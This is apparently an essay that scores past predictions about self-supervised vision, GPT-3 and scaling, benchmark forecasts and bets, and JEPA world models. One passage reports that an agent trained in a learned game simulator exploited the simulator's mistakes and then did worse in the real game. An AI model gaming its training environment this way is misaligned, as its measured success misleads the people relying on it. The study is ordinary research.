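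None of this overturns the result of the bet. When Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained MoCo on 100 million Flickr photographs, it still scored 74.7 on Pascal, against 74.4 for pretraining with ImageNet labels. But the gains from more data were small. Using about 940 million Instagram pictures, over 700 times as many as in ImageNet, raised MoCo's score from 74.9 with ImageNet images to 75.6, and those pictures came from hashtags related to ImageNet's categories.

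### CLIP and tasks without training

MoCo and PIRL are level-one methods. OpenAI's CLIP, announced in January 2021, went further by using captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how CLIP trained one network for images and another for text on 400 million internet images and their accompanying text. The networks were trained to match each image in a batch to its caption and each caption to its image, using the same kind of loss as InfoNCE.

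After training, CLIP can classify images using text descriptions of the categories. A website could sort film posters by genre without any labelled posters by writing a phrase for each genre, such as "a poster for a horror film" or "a poster for a comedy", and turning each phrase into a vector. CLIP then assigns each poster to the phrase whose vector is closest to the poster's. This method classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, which had learned from 1.28 million labelled examples.

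This is level-two generality, but only for tasks that amount to choosing among descriptions. CLIP can't explain a poster or reliably count the people on it. It also did poorly on images unlike those in its training data. For example, it recognized handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, which a simple classifier working on raw pixels can beat. CLIP would not have clearly settled the bet either, because people wrote the captions it was trained on.

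CLIP's most striking results were on pictures that usually confuse image classifiers. On sketches of ImageNet's objects it scored 60.2%, against 25.2% for a supervised network with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of this advantage: the amount of training data, its variety, the captions, the use of text at test time, and the contrastive training objective. They recovered the original Flickr text for about 460,000 ImageNet pictures so that they could train with and without language on the same images. Variety in the training data explained nearly all of the advantage, which many readers had credited to language or the contrastive method. Contrastive learning therefore deserves at most part of the credit for this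 ability, because another method trained on equally varied pictures should share it.

### The "dark matter" prediction

In March 2021 LeCun and Ishan Misra, one of PIRL's two inventors, published an essay on Facebook's AI website, *Self-supervised learning: The dark matter of intelligence*. They observed that small children can recognise cows after seeing a few drawings, while supervised systems need many labelled examples. They argued that children can do this because they have background knowledge about how the world works. They called self-supervised learning "one of the most promising ways" to build such knowledge and approximate common sense, and expected it to bring AI closer to human-level intelligence.

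The essay names an ability and a method but no date, and almost any progress would count as "closer", so it cannot be scored as a forecast of timing. It can still be judged on whether the field has moved in the direction it predicted.

The predictions have come true if self-supervised learning includes learning from text. LeCun and Misra cited language models as the success that vision should repeat, and today's chatbots start from self-supervised training on text. The record is much weaker if the claim is that machines would get their common sense by watching the world. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ishan Misra* (2021) introduced Misra as working with LeCun to repeat GPT-3's success in images and video. Contrastive learning from images alone never repeated that success, because its models can't take instructions.

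Other methods have come closer. Efros described a model, trained on 1.68 billion images, that predicts the next piece of a picture much as GPT-3 predicts the next word. Users can give it few-shot prompts made of pictures instead of words. When shown a few pairs, such as photographs and their outlines, it applies the same change to a new picture. But in 2023 Efros said the field was "still at the beginning of the journey".

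LeCun and Misra deserve credit for one warning in their essay, that contrastive learning was inefficient for images. They argued that a picture can differ from others in so many ways that the network needs a huge number of comparisons. They favoured methods without such comparisons, and LeCun later built his case for world models on one of them, called JEPA. The leading image-only methods since then have mostly dropped the comparisons too. One of them, the masked autoencoder of 2021, hides most of a picture and trains a network to fill in the hidden part. According to Gupta's *Self-Supervision*, it did better than pretraining with ImageNet's labels.

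### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors for other software to use. Meta's DINOv3 is the strongest image-only example from 2025. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with seven billion weights to give matching outputs for different crops of a picture, without comparing it to other pictures. With its weights frozen, the network matched or beat specialised systems at detecting objects and at labelling every pixel of a scene. Efros's side has clearly won the argument here. But the researchers selected about 1.7 billion training images from a pool of roughly 17 billion, partly for variety and partly for similarity to established collections, so curation still matters even though software now does most of it.

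CLIP's descendants now serve as the vision component in many models that handle both pictures and text. A CLIP-style encoder turns each picture into vectors and passes them to a language model, which handles the instructions, the reasoning and the answer. Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025, uses an encoder called SigLIP, which is trained to judge each pairing of image and caption separately. Captions may not be essential even for this use. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that large encoders trained only on images could match CLIP at supporting a language model that answers questions about pictures.

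Hays told students in 2026 that self-supervised methods were "pretty close" to supervised ones but needed longer training, larger models and careful tuning. This slightly understates their progress, since his examples stop at 2022. His verdict that the gelato bet was "just a bit premature" is fair.

### The early signals in March 2021

In September 2014, almost all the signals for Efros's bet were untested. Much more evidence was available by the time of the "dark matter" essay, and image-only learning and CLIP need separate columns. The studies by Tian and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues do not count because they came after the essay.

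| Early signal | MoCo, PIRL and SimCLR | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the authors chose | Present: MoCo's 74.9 on Pascal detection, against 74.4 with labels | Present: 76.2% on ImageNet without its labelled examples |
| Gain on tasks not used in development | Present: MoCo scored 50.1 at mapping the surface of people's bodies, against 48.3 with labels | Not tested cleanly: CLIP did well on many collections, but its makers had consulted results on some of them while developing it |
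| Fewer labelled examples needed | Present: with 1% of ImageNet's labels, PIRL had the right answer in its first five guesses 57.2% of the time, against 22.0% without pretraining | Present: with no examples, about as accurate on average as a linear classifier given four per category |
| Steady improvement with scale | Present but weak: over 700 times as many pictures added 0.7 points to MoCo's score | Present: average error fell smoothly over a 44-fold range of computation |
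| New tasks done without further training | Absent | Present, for choosing among descriptions |
| Performance on tests built to defeat shortcuts | Not tested in the papers on MoCo and PIRL | Present: 60.2% on sketches, against 25.2% for a comparable supervised network |
| Enthusiasm and money | Present: Facebook was training networks on a billion Instagram pictures | Present: wide press coverage alongside DALL·E |

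CLIP could take on new tasks without further training, a signal that both word2vec and BERT lacked, and it spread to a wider range of uses than MoCo or PIRL. The image-only column supports only a level-one forecast. The weak gain from extra pictures gave a specific reason to doubt the essay's larger hope, because a machine that is supposed to learn by watching the world should improve a lot when it sees more of it.

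## Scoring the predictions made for GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, could attempt new language tasks from a written request and a few examples. Observers immediately disagreed about whether it was a step towards general AI or just a bigger version of an existing model. Most of the later forecasts that gave dates underestimated how quickly language models would improve, particularly in mathematics. It is harder to judge how much of that progress came from pretraining, because the models that beat those forecasts had also gone through increasingly elaborate post-training.

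### Next-word prediction and few-shot prompting

GPT-3 learned to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a text of *N* tokens, training reduces the average error:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w₁* … *wᵢ₋₁*), with the sum running from *i* = 1 to *N*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the error for that token is 0.69, and at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11. GPT-3, unlike BERT, uses only the preceding tokens, so it can also generate text. A program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

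The film website from earlier could use this to find reviews that give away the ending. Its owners would write a prompt such as:

> Review: "The chases are superb, but the jokes fall flat." Gives away the ending: no
>
> Review: "I never guessed that the butler did it." Gives away the ending: yes
>
> Review: "The ship sinks and only the cook survives." Gives away the ending:

In a text with this pattern, the next word is almost certainly "yes" or "no", and a good predictor will favour "yes". The website uses that word as the answer. The model's weights don't change, so the same copy can translate a letter a second later.

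Brown and colleagues call a prompt few-shot when it holds as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100, one-shot when it holds a single example, and zero-shot when it holds only an instruction. They suggest that models learn to use examples in a prompt during pretraining because web text is full of repeated small tasks, such as lists of corrected spellings, where recognizing the pattern helps a model predict the next item.

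### GPT-3's results in May 2020

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same design, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. Only the largest was good at arithmetic:

| Task, with examples in the prompt | 13 billion weights | 175 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About half right | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | About half right | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80.2% |
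| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | Under 10% | 25–26% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29.2% |

Memorisation explains little of GPT-3's success at addition. A search of the training data found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit addition problems, and GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

The team also used 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In one, the test-taker must pick the pair of words related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness", and the answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy". GPT-3 got 65.2% right when given a few examples, while college applicants averaged 57% and guessing would get 20%. With no examples it got 53.7%, slightly below the applicants' average.

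In another test, the prompt defined an invented word and asked for a sentence using it. When the prompt defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". It also used four other invented words correctly, although it spelled the past tense of "screeg" as "screeghed". Five successes are too few to establish a success rate, and the team did not compute one.

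Word-unscrambling tests give better evidence that the examples in a prompt matter. When the testers inserted random symbols between the letters of words, GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words with an instruction alone and 67% with examples. But it almost never recovered a word spelled backwards. It also scored 49.4% on Word in Context (WiC), which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

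### Gwern's case for scaling

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion from these results in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern had expected the gains from size to fade by about 100 billion weights, but wrote that "the scaling curves still are not bending". The essay also gives a reason to expect new abilities. A small network reduces its error most easily by memorising facts and surface patterns. But no network can memorise every sum on the internet, so a large enough one trained on enough text eventually does better by learning to add. By the same reasoning, models should learn more general methods as they grow.

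Gwern correctly predicted that larger models would have new abilities, when many researchers were unimpressed. The prediction had no date, which limits the credit. Gwern also made a more specific forecast that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a hard test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, would "fall" by the time models had ten trillion weights. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande, and people score 94.0%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, but we can't score the forecast precisely because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size and Gwern did not define "fall".

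Gwern misjudged how other organisations would react. In the essay, Gwern called it unlikely that many would change their research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google, Meta and many others did both.

### Nostalgebraist's case against the paper

The blogger Nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called the GPT-3 paper disappointing within days of its release. GPT-3's few-shot results improved with model size on average, but on many individual tasks, such as WiC, the curve looked nearly flat by 175 billion weights, and the gap to fine-tuned models seemed unlikely to close. Nostalgebraist also doubted that anyone would want to rely on few-shot prompting, since in practical projects a few days of labelling examples usually gave better results than any prompt.

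WiC did not stay flat. A commenter on the post reported that another user, Matt Brockman, had closed half the gap by rewording the prompt. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, scored above chance on it. Other tests on which fine-tuned models had led GPT-3 also moved, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records:

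| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model in 2020 | GPT-4, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 51.5 | 78.5 | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 77.7 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.5 | 89.1 | 80.9 |

Nostalgebraist had already seen encouraging trends on ARC and WinoGrande. On DROP, GPT-4 cut the gap from 53 points to 8 but still trailed a specialised system from 2020. So the prediction that fine-tuning would keep its lead was wrong on many tasks and partly right on some. It was also wrong as a forecast of what people would prefer, since hundreds of millions of people now give models instructions and few of them have ever fine-tuned one.

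In a later review of the post, Nostalgebraist still endorsed most of the criticism but admitted not having realised that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting as a practical product. Nostalgebraist also withdrew a remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable in 2020.

One criticism that has held up is Nostalgebraist's question about what a model could learn from the examples in a prompt, since nobody learns French from a few dozen sentences. *larger language models may disappoint you*, which Nostalgebraist wrote in July 2021, describes experiments by another blogger, janus, who found that when GPT-3 failed at zero-shot translation, it often hadn't tried to translate. It would print a blank line or repeat the French. The model could already translate, and the examples indicated that it should. Prompting can therefore badly underestimate what a model can do,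 which Nostalgebraist said was a reason to expect more from GPT-3.

In the 2021 essay, Nostalgebraist also predicted that larger models would automate routine language work but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". The forecast about routine work has largely come true. Judged by outcome, the one about reasoning was badly wrong, as AI's recent record in mathematics shows. However, Nostalgebraist was writing about the effects of size alone, and later gains in reasoning depended heavily on reinforcement learning.

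### The 157 prompts of Marcus and Davis

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that GPT-3 did not understand what it wrote, and gave six examples. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it wrote this because similar sentences often follow stories in which someone drinks a liquid they can't smell. They argued that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but had learned nothing about the world.

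Marcus and Davis list all 157 continuations in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game handled well. The list also contains near-duplicates, and some verdicts are debatable. For example, they marked GPT-3 wrong for having a diner without a spoon borrow one from a neighbour, because they said nobody does this in a restaurant.

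These prompts are good evidence that GPT-3 made elementary mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often it made them. Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that a better prompt would help. They found a longer version of the juice question that GPT-3 answered correctly, but pointed out that a user can't know in advance which wording will work, which was a fair description of the model in 2020.

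Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried the six published prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, it got four right and half a mark for a fifth, in which a lawyer considers going to court in a bathing suit. In the grape juice prompt, it now had the drinker take a sip to see whether the juice spoiled the taste. It also got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2. Alexander also tried similar questions, to check that OpenAI had not added the published ones to the training data.

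Alexander credited the improvement to size, but by then OpenAI had also trained its GPT-3 models to follow instructions, which may have contributed as much. Marcus and Davis had doubted that GPT-3 was an important step towards general AI. That doubt now looks mistaken, since today's most general systems descend directly from GPT-3. Their statement that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence" is harder to score. In a later exchange on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who appears to be Marcus made the narrower claim that scaling up training data alone would not solve reasoning or stop models from inventing facts. That claim has held up so far, since models still invent facts and the largest gains in reasoning came with other methods.

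### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered longer periods. Its participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Institute scored the early answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

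| Forecast | Stated | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest: best MMLU score by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Superforecasters: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Gold-level scores in July 2025 | Too low |
| Specialists: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Gold-level scores in July 2025 | Too low |

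The squared error on the Olympiad question is 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One question isn't enough to show that either group forecasts badly. But all four errors were underestimates of progress, and Steinhardt's forecasters had not expected the MATH result until about 2025.

Steinhardt's contest also covered resistance to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier, but progress there was slower than forecast. The forecasters failed to predict a jump in language models, though they were not too cautious about every area of AI.

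Researchers in the field had little faith in scaling. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 480 people working on language processing. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field this century, though respondents had guessed that 47% would. The statement can't be scored yet because its deadline is the end of the century. Anyone who inferred from the talk of 2022 that specialists agreed on the promise of scaling would have been wrong, but the specialists' caution was also a poor guide to the next three years.

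### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's post *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* offered two bets against people who thought dangerous AI might be only a few years away. The first was $500 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur before 2026. The second was $500 against $1,500 on the same claim with a deadline of 2030.

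Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu on 23 December. Neither had strictly lost yet. By July 2025 at least two milestones had occurred, because OpenAI's o1 had passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and two companies' models had reached the gold standard at the Olympiad. The bet was therefore too pessimistic about AI, and the mistake was clear well before the deadline. Barnett went back over each milestone to find out why:

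| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing gives 25%, and the existing trend would pass 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion | The existing trend would have got there |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on competition problems in APPS, a programming test | Faulty tests accept some incorrect programs |
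| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than one expert had suggested |
| A robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes at near-human speed | Still suspected the bet was right |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than this in a lifetime |

Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and downloaded the problems only after making the bet. The previous record of 6.9%, which had made MATH look very difficult, came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and nobody had fine-tuned anything larger. Three years after the bet, the robot and the car still did not exist, and these physical tasks were the ones where caution had proved right.

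A bet is also weaker evidence of someone's beliefs than it seems. At $500 against $1,500, Barnett and Besiroglu would profit on average if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. When Barnett announced in a comment that people had taken the bets, he wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 one. Neither of them thought the milestones amounted to general AI. By December 2022, according to *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett had moved his median date for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047.

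### Gwern's forecasts for 2022 to 2024

In May 2022, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* listed expectations for the next two years but gave no probabilities. Gwern later added notes on how some had turned out, and the table includes those notes.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong. Gwern calls this the most important mistake: ChatGPT's popularity panicked them into releasing models |
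| Video is the next medium that AI will learn to generate | Right. OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora in February 2024 |
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial images without special methods | Not yet proven, by Gwern's 2025 note |
| Neural networks will start to replace older methods on tables of data | Largely true, by Gwern's own mark |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Doubtful. By May 2024 Waymo was selling about 50,000 driverless rides a week |
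| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden advance | Right, slightly late. A Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2024 |

Gwern was much better at predicting what models would do than what companies would do with them. Gwern's forecast on adversarial images was wrong in the same direction as the one from Steinhardt's professionals, though the two disagreed about nearly everything else. Resistance to deliberate attack did not improve with scale the way exam scores did.

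### Alexander's bet on image generators

Alexander made his own bet in June 2022. The image generator DALL-E 2 often arranged the right objects wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. A reader called Vitor thought fixing this would require a real model of the world, while Alexander expected a slightly better language model to be enough.

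Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet on image generators. On 1 June 2025, the best available generator would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Scott Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. DALL-E 2 had failed all five. Alexander declared victory after three months, based on a newer model's pictures, but independent graders decided that it had succeeded on only one prompt. In January 2024 they decided that DALL-E 3 had succeeded on two. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on all five by the deadline, and Gwern, whom the bettors had named as judge, ruled that Alexander had won.

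He was right about the outcome, but other forecasters expected it too soon. In Metaculus' *ai image model bet in 2023* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance of success during 2023 at 90%. Success did not come that year, so their squared error was 0.81, nearly as large as the specialists' on the Olympiad. Enthusiasts can be as badly calibrated as sceptics when the outcome depends on the last few details of a picture.

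In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered arranging parts into wholes. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. GPT-4o failed four times to draw a new scene with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other figures. This objection is sound because success on five known prompts can settle a bet without demonstrating a general skill.

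Marcus also had a favourite test, which was to ask for a picture of a horse riding an astronaut. In June 2025 he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed it four times out of four. Ten months later Willison (2026) published a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Marcus predicts that failures of this general kind will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and that forecast has not failed yet.

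### How much of the progress came from pretraining

The original GPT-3 had no post-training, so its ability to take on new tasks from a prompt clearly came from next-word prediction. The level-two predictions made in 2020 were right about both the outcome and its cause. For later abilities, the best evidence of the cause comes from comparing a model with and without post-training.

Instruction tuning made models much more useful. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 on good answers written by people and then on people's rankings of the model's outputs. Human judges preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-weight model. But instruction tuning apparently added little knowledge. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a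 range of exams before this kind of training and 74.0% after it, according to OpenAI's technical report.

About three fifths of the 2022 gain on MATH came from more pretraining, and the rest came from extra computation at the time of use. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started from PaLM, which scored 8.8%. Further pretraining on scientific and mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model write out many solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%.

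Reinforcement learning contributed more in later models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's accuracy on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and, without being shown how, it began to write much longer reasoning before answering.

Reinforcement learning may not deserve all the credit for that jump. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained models, when allowed a large number of attempts, could solve at least as many problems as versions trained further with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the pretrained models already had the ability and reinforcement learning made it reliable. But that ability is of little use to someone who can't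 recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, and the finding may not hold for the much longer training that companies have done since.

Today's agents also run programs, search the web and correct their own errors over many hours. The predictions deserve a "partial" score for attribution. Pretraining supplied the knowledge and rough skills, and every leading system uses it. But someone who predicted in 2020 that larger GPTs would reason well with no other change in method was wrong about how it would happen.

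### General ability in late 2026

Language models are now far beyond level two. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

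AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is intractable. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 description of language models as cutting and pasting text. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

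Agents perform less impressively on ordinary research work inside a company. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These tasks are much shorter than METR's longest ones. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

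Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning plausibly explains this, since it works best when a program can check the answer, as with a proof, and no existing program can check whether a business plan is wise. However, METR does find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

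AI has not reached level three, which requires it to do most of the intellectual work that human experts do. If METR's trend continued, models would complete month-long tasks half the time within about ten months, but only on tasks like those METR uses. A tax lawyer's employer would want a much higher success rate on less clearly specified work.

### The early signals in 2020

Between May and August 2020, when the three readings appeared, the signals for GPT-3 were as follows:

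| Early signal | Mark | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the authors chose | Present | 71.8 on SuperGLUE, against 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT, though the record was 89.0 |
| Gain on tasks not used in development | Present | 65.2% on SAT analogies; 67% at removing symbols from words |
| Fewer labelled examples needed | Present | 32 examples per SuperGLUE task; BERT had trained on about 125,000 in all |
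| Steady improvement with scale | Present | Average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, though unevenly from task to task |
| New tasks done without further training | Present | Translation, arithmetic, invented words and dozens of others |
| Performance on tests built to defeat shortcuts | Present but weak | On the hardest part of ANLI, an inference test built from questions that had fooled earlier models, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the record |
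| Enthusiasm and money | Weak in May, present by August | Gwern thought the paper had "sunk almost without a trace"; by August hundreds of media outlets had covered it |

GPT-3 could do a wider range of new tasks without further training than CLIP could the following year. Its ordinary benchmark scores were much less striking, which is largely why Nostalgebraist was disappointed. On SuperGLUE, it scored well below a fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights. Its ANLI result was also easy to dismiss, because every smaller version of GPT-3 had scored at chance and the largest was still wrong more often than right.

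## Scoring the predictions made so far for world models

Most of the predictions about world models can't be scored yet. LeCun has said that they will displace language models, but his deadlines fall between 2028 and 2030, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no deadlines for their claims about their video generators. LeCun's older statements about language models are easier to check, and at least one was wrong. The best evidence so far comes from robotics. Pretraining on video helps robots, but in November 2026 the two highest-ranked systems in one index of robot control were general-purpose language models.

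### Three kinds of system with one name

Quanta Magazine traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions in it before taking them. AI researchers now use the term for at least three kinds of system.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a learned simulator for planning and tested it on a video game about dodging fireballs. One network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. A second predicted the next list from the current one and the player's move, and a third, very small network chose the moves. The third network trained only in this simulator, then survived for an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, which counts as solved at 750. But when Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator less random, the third network learned to exploit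 the simulator's mistakes. It then lasted 2,086 steps in the simulator and only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than with random moves.

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, works on the same principle. According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, it built a world model from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then improved by trial and error inside that model until it could mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. DeepMind's team reported that it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of attempts.

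Video generators predict images for people to look at. OpenAI's Sora, announced in February 2024, turns a written description into a video. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene that a user can walk around in for a few minutes. These systems aim to produce plausible images, but they can fail to keep objects consistent. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of a dog that runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and then the love seat turns into a sofa. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, tries to avoid this by tying every image to a position in space. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that can redraw a real place from two or three photographs, and the company reports that the model does this better than specialised systems.

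LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what will happen without generating the video frames. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, lists video generators among the things world models should not be. A success for Sora or Genie therefore can't count as a success for LeCun's method.

### How JEPA learns

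A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares JEPA's solution with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained the best-known example, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. Training works like this:

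1. A program hides large blocks of a video clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part, the context, into vectors.
3. A second copy of the encoder turns the whole clip into vectors. Those for the hidden blocks are the targets.
4. Another network, the predictor, guesses the targets from the context and the positions of the hidden blocks.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the guesses closer.

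The error for each hidden block is:

*L* = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *m*) − sg(*Ē*(*y*))‖₁

- *x* is the visible part of the clip and *y* is the whole clip.
- *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor.
- *m* gives the position of the hidden block.
- *Ē* is the second copy of the encoder. Its weights are a slow-moving average of *E*'s.
- sg, short for "stop gradient", means that training treats the target as fixed and does not adjust *Ē* to make the guess look better.
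- ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two vectors.

If the target is (0.9, −0.2) and the predictor outputs (0.6, 0.1), the error is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

This training can fail if the encoder gives every clip the same vector, say (0, 0). The predictor could then always be right, but the vectors would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. Contrastive learning avoids it by pushing the vectors of different pictures apart. V-JEPA 2 relies on the slow copy and the fixed targets, which in practice prevent collapse.

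LeCun's slides also describe a newer remedy, which adds a second term to the error:

*L* = prediction error + λ*R*

*R* measures how far the vectors for many different inputs differ from a round, bell-shaped cloud, and λ sets the weight given to *R*. If every input had the same vector, the cloud would shrink to a point and *R* would be large. LeWorldModel, a JEPA from March 2026, uses this method.

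### How JEPA plans

So far the model can only fill in missing video, because it has never learned what an action does. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, *P′*, on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, together with the arms' movements. Given the current scene and a movement *a*, *P′* predicts the encoding of the scene that would follow. The program then looks for the movement with the lowest value of:

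*F*(*a*) = ‖*P′*(*E*(now), *a*) − *E*(goal)‖₁

Here "now" is the current camera image and "goal" is a photograph of the desired result. Suppose moving left gives a predicted distance of 1.2 from the goal, moving down 0.9, and moving right 0.7. The arm moves right, the camera takes another picture, and the program plans again. The real system compares hundreds of candidate movements each time.

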